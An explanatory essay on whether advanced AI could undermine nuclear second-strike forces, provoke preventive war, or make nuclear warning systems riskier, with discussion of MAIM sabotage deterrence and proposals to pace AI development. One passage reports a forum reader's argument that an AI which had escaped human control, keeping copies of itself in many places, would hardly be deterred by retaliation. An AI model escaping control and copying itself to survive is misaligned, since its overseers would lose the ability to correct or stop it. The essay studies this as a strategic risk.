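Watching the whole ocean would take more than a million drones if each could detect a submarine within 10 kilometres, and so cover about 314 square kilometres. Following each submarine from its home port would take far fewer, but the drones would have to keep up for months without being noticed, often starting in waters that the defender patrols. Winter-Levy points out that current underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances.

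For part of the Cold War, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow passages, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy did better than is commonly recognised, but says it was never close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. The episode shows that one side can gain an advantage when the other adapts slowly, but also that finding submarines is only part of a first strike.

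The defender can add noise, interfere with sensors, or send out decoys that play recordings of a submarine. It can also keep its submarines near home, where its own sensors and ships protect them. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move their submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, respectively. Satellites could still watch a lake, but enemy ships and drones would have great difficulty getting in.

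Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years. That is reassuring if detection improves at about its usual pace, but less so if AGI does decades of sensor research in a few years. Navies would still have to build the new sensors and put them in the sea. Much of what navies know about detection is classified, so outsiders can't say confidently how far navies are from the limit of what it can achieve.

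### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in forests, in tunnels and under bridges. AI is good at tasks like picking out trucks in huge numbers of satellite images. The United States probably collects far more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training an AI to recognise them.

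More frequent images would help an attacker a great deal, because the area in which a moving launcher could be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres after half an hour, but only about 35 square kilometres after five minutes. The defender can enlarge this area by driving faster, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in.

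Pimpale thinks that finding launchers is the part of a disarming strike most likely to succeed technically, and that continuous satellite coverage hardly depends on advances in AI. In peacetime, most launchers are parked at known bases, so a surprise attack might not have to search for many of them. A country that feared such an attack could send more of them out on patrol, but this would cause more accidents and wear on the trucks.

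Once mobile launchers have left their bases, the countermeasures can be simple. A country can cover stretches of road with netting, move launchers at night or under cloud, and build decoys. In a crisis it might attack the satellites that track them, though this could start the war it hoped to prevent. If a country had 100 launchers and built nine convincing decoys for each, an attacker who couldn't tell them apart would have 1,000 targets. Aiming one warhead at each would use nearly two thirds of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States, leaving about 550 for other targets such as silos and submarine bases.

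Pimpale accepts that a country could put up many of these defences within months, and that many launchers would probably survive if it hid them in well-built tunnels. He argues that hiding them this way would be expensive and would lose much of the advantage of launchers that can use any road. That is true, but the launchers would still serve their purpose, which is to survive a first strike.

The RAND researcher Edward Geist gives the most theoretical reason for doubting that better sensors and computers would expose hidden weapons. Part of his argument, as Lin (2025) explains in a review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, is that data may be wrong because a sensor is faulty or an enemy has tricked it. Deciding which data to ignore requires a theory about the enemy's deceptions, and more data from the same doubtful sources may not provide that theory.

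The other part is about computational complexity. The interpretation of one sighting often depends on others. Whether a blurred vehicle is a launcher may depend on whether it is the one another satellite saw an hour earlier, which may depend on a third sighting. Adding sensors rules out some explanations, but the computation needed to fit the evidence together can grow faster than the available computing power, and the launchers may move before it finishes.

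Lin points out that this result covers only the worst cases. Real battlefields may be easier, and approximate answers often take much less computation. Those are good reasons to expect AI to be useful in ordinary war, but they are weaker for a nuclear second strike, because the defender can deliberately make the problem hard and an approximate map that leaves out one submarine could be disastrous. Still, complexity theory doesn't show that any particular country's launchers are safe.

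Deception seems a stronger defence than computational complexity, since no amount of computing can tell a launcher from a decoy if the sensors receive the same signals from both. AI could also greatly improve deception. Karadeniz (2025), in another review titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. The defender has an advantage in building them because it knows its own launchers and can test its decoys against them, while the attacker has to guess what both look like.

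Specialists disagreed about this well before the current generation of AI. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a 2017 workshop where one group, mostly nuclear security experts, concluded that AI could track and target retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, thought states could prevent this by fooling the AI.

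### Intercepting the missiles that survive

A missile defence that could stop a few dozen warheads would make a first strike much easier, because the attacker could miss a submarine or several launchers and still succeed. The defence would have to find missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, all within about half an hour. AI could help to predict trajectories and recognise decoys, and perhaps to design lighter interceptors.

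The traditional objection to missile defence is cost. In Pimpale's example, a country can add a nuclear missile to its arsenal for $1 million, but its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. Pimpale argues that AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles by doing most of the design, testing paperwork and management. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend a tenth as much as the attacker.

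The example assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. According to Pimpale's longer version, current American ground-based interceptors have about a 55% chance of hitting a warhead, and four independent shots would raise that to 96%. Most orbiting interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world when a missile takes off. The US Congressional Budget Office based its cost estimate for President Trump's planned missile shield on a system with 7,800 of them. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*, they could engage only ten targets at once, or one for every 780 interceptors.

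| Interceptors needed per missile | Cost of stopping one missile at $10 million per interceptor | Cost at $100,000 per interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 4 | $40 million | $400,000 |
| 780 | $7.8 billion | $78 million |

With four shots per missile, Pimpale's conclusion holds easily. But with 780 interceptors per missile, defence would cost 78 times as much as the missile, and each interceptor would have to cost less than about $1,300 for defence to break even. The $1 million price for a missile is also unrealistically low. A real intercontinental missile costs tens of millions of dollars and needs a silo, truck or submarine, so cheap orbiting interceptors might come much closer to breaking even than the last row implies.

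A hundredfold fall in the price of an interceptor is much harder to justify. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28–48% of their spending, administration and sales took 21–22%, and making and delivering products took 31–51%. If AI eliminated the first two costs, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A hundredfold fall would also require the cost of making and delivering products to fall by 97% or 98%.

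Some of that cost is also for office work, because the price of each component includes the supplier's engineering costs. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. It can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. AI could therefore save more than the companies' accounts suggest, but it would not remove the cost of metal, propellant, factory labour or flight tests. In his longer version, Pimpale forecasts that the cost of an American ground-based interceptor would fall from $70 million to about $3 million, a factor of 23. He thinks part of that saving would be possible without AI, by using a cheaper manufacturer.

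Construction would then become the main expense. Each American interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual work and materials, but several cheap interceptors could share one site. AI-designed robots might eventually make construction cheaper. Until then, production lines and the number of available rocket launches would limit how fast a country could build a shield. Pimpale thinks building one would take three to five years.

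The Budget Office estimated that its system would cost nearly $1.2 trillion over 20 years. More than 60% of that was for deploying and maintaining the orbiting interceptors, or over $90 million for each of the 7,800 places in the constellation. PBS News' *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) notes that the design was illustrative because the administration had not proposed a specific system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the Pentagon expects to spend about $185 billion on its programme over ten years. It also reports the Budget Office's warning that even its more expensive system might not stop a major attack by a country as powerful as the United States.

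A first strike would leave fewer missiles for the shield to stop, but a surviving submarine can fire many of them from one place in quick succession. If it fired 16 almost simultaneously, the Budget Office's ratio of about 780 interceptors per missile would require about 12,500 in orbit. Pimpale suggests 100,000, for about $20 billion. At the Budget Office's ratio, they could stop 128 missiles, but at the 10,000 per missile that he uses in one illustration, they could stop only ten. Nobody outside government can narrow that range much without knowing how quickly the missiles climb and how quickly the interceptors can reach them.

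Pimpale also assumes that AI makes the leader's interceptors cheaper but not its rival's missiles. If both prices fell tenfold, their ratio would stay the same. China has its own AI industry, and even a country without one can use freely available models that are only months behind the best. Decoys are particularly easy for a rival to add because they can be much simpler than the interceptors that have to hit them.

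A country can also deliver nuclear weapons without a ballistic missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and attack coastal cities, and Geist and Lohn describe it as a response to American missile defences and first-strike capability. Fearon adds that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country in advance, as drug gangs smuggle cocaine and Ukraine smuggled the drones it used against Russian airfields. This would be very dangerous, since the discovery of one device might start a war. But because states could do it, an attacker couldn't be sure of its safety even with a perfect missile shield.

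### Disabling nuclear command and control

An attacker might also try to keep the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The American command network consists of more than 150 separate systems, including early-warning satellites, radars, aircraft and underground command posts. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI wouldn't help much against those bunkers, because their depth protects them even if an attacker knows where they are.

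Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help defeat a second strike, and also the hardest to assess. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and parts of nuclear command systems are old. But these networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and many have no connection to the internet. An attacker would usually need to stay inside a network undetected for a long time. If the defender found the intruder, it could repair the flaw or might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real system, and a copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about a very secret network.

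AI could help the defender find and fix the same flaws first. The defender can inspect its own systems, which is a great advantage, but replacing old equipment may take years even after someone finds a problem.

A successful attack on a country's communications would probably delay retaliation, which might matter if it gave the attacker time to find the last launchers. It is much less likely to prevent retaliation permanently. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Pimpale also doubts that cutting communications could completely stop a prepared country from retaliating.

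Attackers could also target the warning systems that tell leaders a strike is coming. Pimpale points to Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model that has found software flaws. He doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but an attacker might use such flaws to confuse or delay it, or to make leaders trust it less.

An AI might suddenly find an important weakness in a system before the people who depend on it know there is anything to fix, and a military laboratory would have little reason to announce the discovery. But if rivals have AI of similar ability, they may find the same weakness at about the same time, so a small lead might not keep the discovery exclusive for long.

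Even if an AI learned to break the encryption that nuclear forces use, those forces could still protect some messages. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. If a table is as long as the messages and nobody uses any part of it twice, no mathematical discovery or computer can reveal what the messages say. But a spy could still copy the table, and an attacker could jam the radio.

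### Whether a fast takeoff would leave time to respond

Nearly all of these countermeasures depend on the defender having time to use them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, argues that nuclear weapons only give a country time to develop its own AI and better ways of protecting its arsenal. It gives the hypothetical example of the United States suddenly acquiring modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to attack before the Soviet Union could catch up.

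According to the essay, the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI and could use the time well. Russia is more vulnerable in the long run, in the essay's view, because despite its huge arsenal it has almost no ability to compete in AI. Smaller nuclear powers would be in the most danger.

Fearon replies that a state without AGI still has many ways to protect its weapons. It can build decoys, send out more launchers, keep more submarines at sea or disconnect computers from the network, all without a technological breakthrough. An attacker also needs time to build what a superintelligence designs, such as submarine-hunting drones. Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to disarm a rival. If that is right, a defender that notices the danger and can hide its launchers within months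 has plenty of time.

Rivals would easily notice if an attacker had to launch thousands of interceptors or fill the sea with drones, but an advance entirely in software might be very hard to detect. Winter-Levy points out that an AI might suddenly become much better at analysing the satellite images and signals a country already collects, and its rivals might not know. A fast takeoff is therefore a greater threat to mobile launchers and computer networks than to submarines in the open ocean. A country that depends mainly on mobile launchers would be wise to build decoys before there is any clear sign that it needs them.

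Fearon's reply is weaker if AGI also leads to the explosive industrial growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible. A country whose automated factories had made it 150 times richer than its rival might be able to afford to attack every launcher and decoy without telling them apart. It could also build sensors and interceptors in numbers that now seem implausible. Two years of preparation might shrink to a few months, though the attacker would still have to rely on an enormous new system that it had never used in a nuclear war.

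That last restraint depends on who makes the decision. One reader of the forum essay objected that AI could be much less sensitive to retaliation than people are, because it could keep copies of itself in many places and rebuild afterwards. The essay's author accepted the general point and extended it to dictators who no longer needed their citizens as workers. A second strike deters only an attacker that values what the strike would destroy, so it might do very little to deter an AI that had already escaped human control.

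A disarming strike against a large, well-prepared nuclear power seems unlikely to be worth the risk for a government that values its cities, even if it has a considerable lead in AI. Pimpale makes a reasonable case that parts of the task will become much cheaper. But his argument requires several of them to succeed together, and his best-known example relies on an enormous fall in the price of interceptors that his figures don't support. The danger is greater for countries with few submarines, few launchers and no AI industry, particularly if takeoff is fast.

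Protecting the second strike could still make nuclear war more likely. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A country that expects AI to cut off its leaders' communications or kill them might let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would greatly increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Horowitz (2026) suggests that nuclear states confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

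Pimpale proposes treaties to limit tracking satellites, interceptors or the computing power that countries use for military research. He thinks the leading country would have little reason to agree, since only its rival would benefit. His view seems too pessimistic, because the leader's own cities would be in danger if a frightened rival put its missiles under automatic control.

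## Whether the race to AGI could start a war

A country might go to war over AGI before anyone had built it. If its leaders expected a rival's AGI to leave them defenceless, they might attack while they still had a good chance of winning. This would be a preventive war, which is one begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Leaders could start such a war even if their fears were mistaken. For example, a government might attack because it believed a rival's AGI would be able to find all its missile submarines, even if no AGI ever could.

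### Why a declining state might attack

In a 1995 article on the causes of war, James Fearon explained why a declining state might fight even when both sides would do better to share what they were fighting over. A simple version of the argument has two periods and a prize worth 1 in each, such as control of a region. The declining state would win a war with probability p now and p′ later, and fighting reduces its payoff by c.

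A war now decides who holds the prize in both periods, so it is worth 2p − c on average. If the state waits, the best it can hope for today is that its rival gives up the whole prize, which is worth 1. Later, the rival only has to offer what the weakened state could get by fighting, which is p′ − c, or nothing if fighting would be pointless. The state therefore fights now if:

2p − c > 1 + max(0, p′ − c)

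The table takes p as 0.7 throughout.

| Case | p′ | c | Fighting now | Waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large decline, cheap war | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | war |
| Smaller decline, cheap war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | peace |
| Large decline, nuclear retaliation | 0.2 | 5 | −3.6 | 1 | peace |
| The same, but the state also expects to lose its own second strike | 0.2 | 5 | −3.6 | −9 | war |

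In the first case, if the rival also loses 0.1 by fighting, it can expect only 0.5 from a war. Splitting the prize 70–30 in both periods would give the declining state 1.4 and the rival 0.6, so both would be better off. But nobody could hold the rival to that split in the second period, when it could keep 0.9 instead of 0.3. With these numbers, the declining state would fight if it thought its rival had more than a 60% chance of pulling ahead.

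Nuclear retaliation prevents the war in the third case because the damage would far exceed the value of the prize. But the formula assumes that a state that waits can lose at most the prize. That is reasonable while the state has a second strike, since its rival can't safely invade. Without one, it might face conquest or destruction. In the last row, this counts as a loss of 10, which makes attacking the less terrible choice. The state would attack even if it thought the chance of that loss was only 47%.

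For this to happen, the expected loss has to be nearly as bad as the nuclear war. Most citizens would probably prefer foreign domination to the destruction of their cities, but a dictator who expected to be overthrown and killed might not.

### When leaders would expect such a shift

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think four things matter, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The last is missing from the simple model, but it mattered around 1900, when Britain let the United States overtake it without a war, partly because it didn't expect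 to have to fight the Americans later.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark points out that telling governments how powerful AGI could be may help them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack.

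They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One likely reason is that a state with AGI would have seen what AGI could do, while a state without it would have to rely on a forecast. But the United States didn't attack to keep its nuclear monopoly, and it held back in the early 1960s, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme.

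Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival country could change leaders' minds.

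China might also prefer to copy American AI. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results and try to put them to better use. Sabotaging those companies would then be counterproductive. This plan makes sense if China can catch up within months, but much less if American AI is improving so fast that stolen software soon becomes obsolete.

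An attack could also fall short of war at first. Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers among the possible methods. Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, during its war, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states could use the threat of sabotage to deter one another's bids for superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and could go on to bomb data centres. If both sides expected this, neither would gain much by trying to build it.

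Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence because the sabotage is meant to prevent harm, not punish it afterwards. The threat can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They most want to deter AI research with no human involvement, which could start an intelligence explosion. They propose that states discuss limits, escalate in steps and eventually accept inspections. They think sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, AI companies have weak security, and few suppliers make the best chips.

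#### Unclear thresholds and hidden progress

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over research gradually. A country could automate a little more of it each month without ever doing anything that clearly justified an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the act that triggers a response is unmistakable.

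Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But a country can easily refrain from attacking a power grid, whereas AI companies would have to give up tools that make them more productive every month to stay well clear of a vague limit on automated research.

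Rivals may also be unable to see how far the automation has gone. MIRI finds the proposal circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It also says an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give rivals months or years. That may be enough time to act, but perhaps not to be sure how far the automation has gone. METR could only roughly estimate Anthropic's acceleration even from inside the company, and a foreign spy agency would usually have much less information.

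#### Whether sabotage would work

Engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and an attack on hardware rarely reaches all of it. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The essay's author has taken part in simulations of an AI race, in which sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped them.

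RAND researchers quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja make the sharper objection that a country might as well attempt its project, since it would lose much the same thing by giving up as by being sabotaged. If a project costs $100 billion and success would be worth $1 trillion, it is worth attempting unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the country would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose a less dangerous kind of research. This is a fair reply, but it means that MAIM might only slow a determined country down.

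#### Escalation

If sabotage only delays AI projects, a state that wants a stronger threat has to threaten something else, and MIRI thinks this would make a wider war much more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger comes from the race itself. A country like Russia, with little AI of its own, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models, so they think agreed steps are safer than improvised ones. They are probably right that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, but a public doctrine could also make leaders more willing to attack on weak evidence.

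Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely MAIM is to work, treating the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

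By the same figures, there is a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. The attacks might be only cyberattacks, so this isn't the chance of war, but 17% is uncomfortably close to the chance of success. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney notes that the steps affect one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

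The proposal also conflicts with RAND's advice on protecting data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading them out, strengthening them and building spares, so that an attack achieves less. Under MAIM, a country that did this might appear to be preparing to take a decisive lead in AI, which would give its rival a reason to strike before the work was finished. Leaving data centres exposed avoids that problem but makes it easier for criminals and hostile states to steal dangerous models. Modest protection against theft seems sensible under either approach, but rushing to move AI development into bunkers could be provocative.

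### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of Nvidia's AI chips. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

If China feared an American lead in AI, it could try to cut off the supply of chips by blockading Taiwan, without attacking American territory. At the growth rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a year without any new chips would leave the world with 40% of the computing power for running AI it would otherwise have had. A blockade of Taiwan would have a smaller effect, because factories elsewhere would keep making chips.

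It would not switch off chips already in American data centres, however, so it might come too late to stop an intelligence explosion driven by software. China would also lose chips and trade that it needs. AI is therefore more likely to add to existing reasons for a war over Taiwan than to cause one alone. If such a war began, both sides would have less reason to spare data centres. Mueller says either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it, and Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American soil would then seem less outlandish.

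American limits on chip sales to China help to preserve an American lead, but they also give China more reason to fear being left behind and less to lose if Taiwan's factories stop working. The United States has loosened the limits several times, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip under certain conditions.

### Whether racing makes war more likely

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: losing it, provoking a war, and losing control of superintelligence because developers neglected safety. A race could cause war partly because AI is much harder to count than missiles. Both sides might expect to win, because each thought it was ahead or did not know that the other had already broken into its computer networks. Automated weapons could also leave leaders less time to think.

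Some people accept the third danger but still favour racing. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down at the critical moment and make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack while the United States was pulling ahead and that the American government would use its lead to work on safety.

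Supporters of racing to AGI often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with example payoffs for two countries. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this leaves out much of the harm a country could do to itself by racing. Suppose the risk of war or losing control reduces the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Each country should then do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or holding back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly suggests that shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

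Rendall and colleagues say China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could help start one. But China's public behaviour is imperfect evidence, since a government that was racing might hide it.

#### The case for a quick arrival

In her chapter of a work written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how advanced anyone else is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that AGI could then make war less likely by helping leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a threat. She therefore favours speeding up development, provided governments could use published tests and the size of training runs to estimate how far others had got.

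The length of the uncertain period matters. A 1% chance of war each year adds up to about 18% over 20 years, so a two-year race would be safer unless it raised the annual chance to nearly 10%, which it might. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in another chapter that AI could transform the military situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had many years to develop ways of avoiding war.

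In the bargaining model, speed is dangerous if it benefits one side much more than the other. If both got AGI at about the same time, neither would expect a large decline. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if rivals are at similar stages and can observe each other's progress. But competition encourages secrecy, and she acknowledges that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing more than its rival.

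### Whether pacing AI would help

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would place evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

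A waiting period would directly limit how suddenly the balance of power could shift. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through about four generations of AI a year, and with a 60-day wait about six. If each generation doubled the quality of the software, quality would improve at most 16-fold a year with the longer wait and 64-fold with the shorter one, compared with 4,096-fold if a new generation arrived every month. In the bargaining model, if war would do little damage and p is 0.7, the declining state fights only if it expects p′ to be below 0.4. Slower progress could make the decline in each period small enough for the two sides to keep making deals.

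If only American companies waited, China would have less to fear, but Americans might worry more about falling behind. Two or three waits would erase a six-month lead if Chinese companies kept their old pace, but the United States could stop waiting before China gained a large advantage. A short wait therefore seems unlikely to provoke a war by itself, though it could be hard to sustain politically.

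An agreement that bound both countries would be better for stability, but only if each could check that the other was complying. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added security processor that could prove how their owner had used them. Inspectors would thoroughly test about one in every thousand finished devices, which would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Governments would also have to keep track of older chips without the processor.

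Better algorithms would gradually make small violations more dangerous. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. Limits on computing power could provide security for a time, but probably not permanently.

Enforcing an agreement could itself lead to an attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that countries enforcing a ban on advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That threat might be credible against a country without nuclear weapons, but it would raise the same problems as MAIM if made against the United States or China. MIRI suggests applying limits earlier, to chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to observe. Governments would then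 have more time to resolve a suspected violation before it looked like an emergency.

Other measures would help even without a treaty. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks, however fast AI progresses. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country had anything to gain from the other losing control of its warheads, and rivals today have nothing to gain from each other losing control of a superintelligence.

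## AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

A nuclear war could also begin by mistake, if a country mistook a false alarm for an attack and fired back. Before a country fires back, people and computers have to detect an attack, judge whether it is real, advise the leader and pass on the leader's decision. AI could help with all of these steps or make them more dangerous.

### Detecting an attack

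In September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites falsely reported incoming American missiles. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction rather than an attack, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, but they would have had only minutes.

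AI might avoid errors like this and recognise a real launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. However, there are no recordings of nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers would have to use simulations. The system might then fail on something the simulations left out, such as an unusual reflection. An enemy, or a third party hoping to start a war, could also feed it false signals.

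Fewer false alarms would help most in a crisis. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once every ten years on average. In a quiet year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack, an alarm is about 99.9% likely to be false, so officers should doubt it. In a tense week with a 1% chance of attack, an alarm is only 16% likely to be false. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, the chance that an alarm in that week is false would fall to 2%.

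This benefit could disappear if officers trusted the system too much, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose officers now catch 99 of every 100 false alarms. If AI prevented 80 of those 100 alarms but officers caught only 90% of the rest, two would get past them instead of one. Horowitz also worries that armed forces might employ fewer watch officers, or none, leaving nobody to do what Petrov did. He expects overconfidence to be most likely while a technology is new. Later, people may trust it less than it deserves.

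Armed forces have strong reasons to be careful, since they want their weapons to work and full control over them. Horowitz therefore doubts that they would fully automate early warning.

### Judging the evidence and advising the leader

Relying on more than one kind of sensor makes a false alarm easier to spot. In 1983, Soviet ground radars did not confirm the satellite warning. AI could compare such evidence faster than people and might notice a contradiction that a tired officer would miss. But if one AI model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could produce two false confirmations. If two sensors each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, both would be wrong together once in a million times. A shared flaw could raise that chance to close to 1 in 1,000.

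Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The essay warns that hypersonic gliders, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. It adds that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that in the Cuban missile crisis they had time to reject many of the most dangerous ones.

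AI could save some of that time by summarising evidence and drafting options. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understood the risks better. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI could instead reinforce leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information. Saving a president three minutes could be very useful, but the president might not have time to check what the summary left out.

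### Passing on the order

The American armed forces are building a joint command network in which AI helps to interpret information from the battlefield. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that one of the project's five priorities is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the network. Software could perhaps route orders around damaged equipment. But an enemy would have good reason to attack a shared network in a conventional war, and the United States might mistake that attack for the start of a nuclear war.

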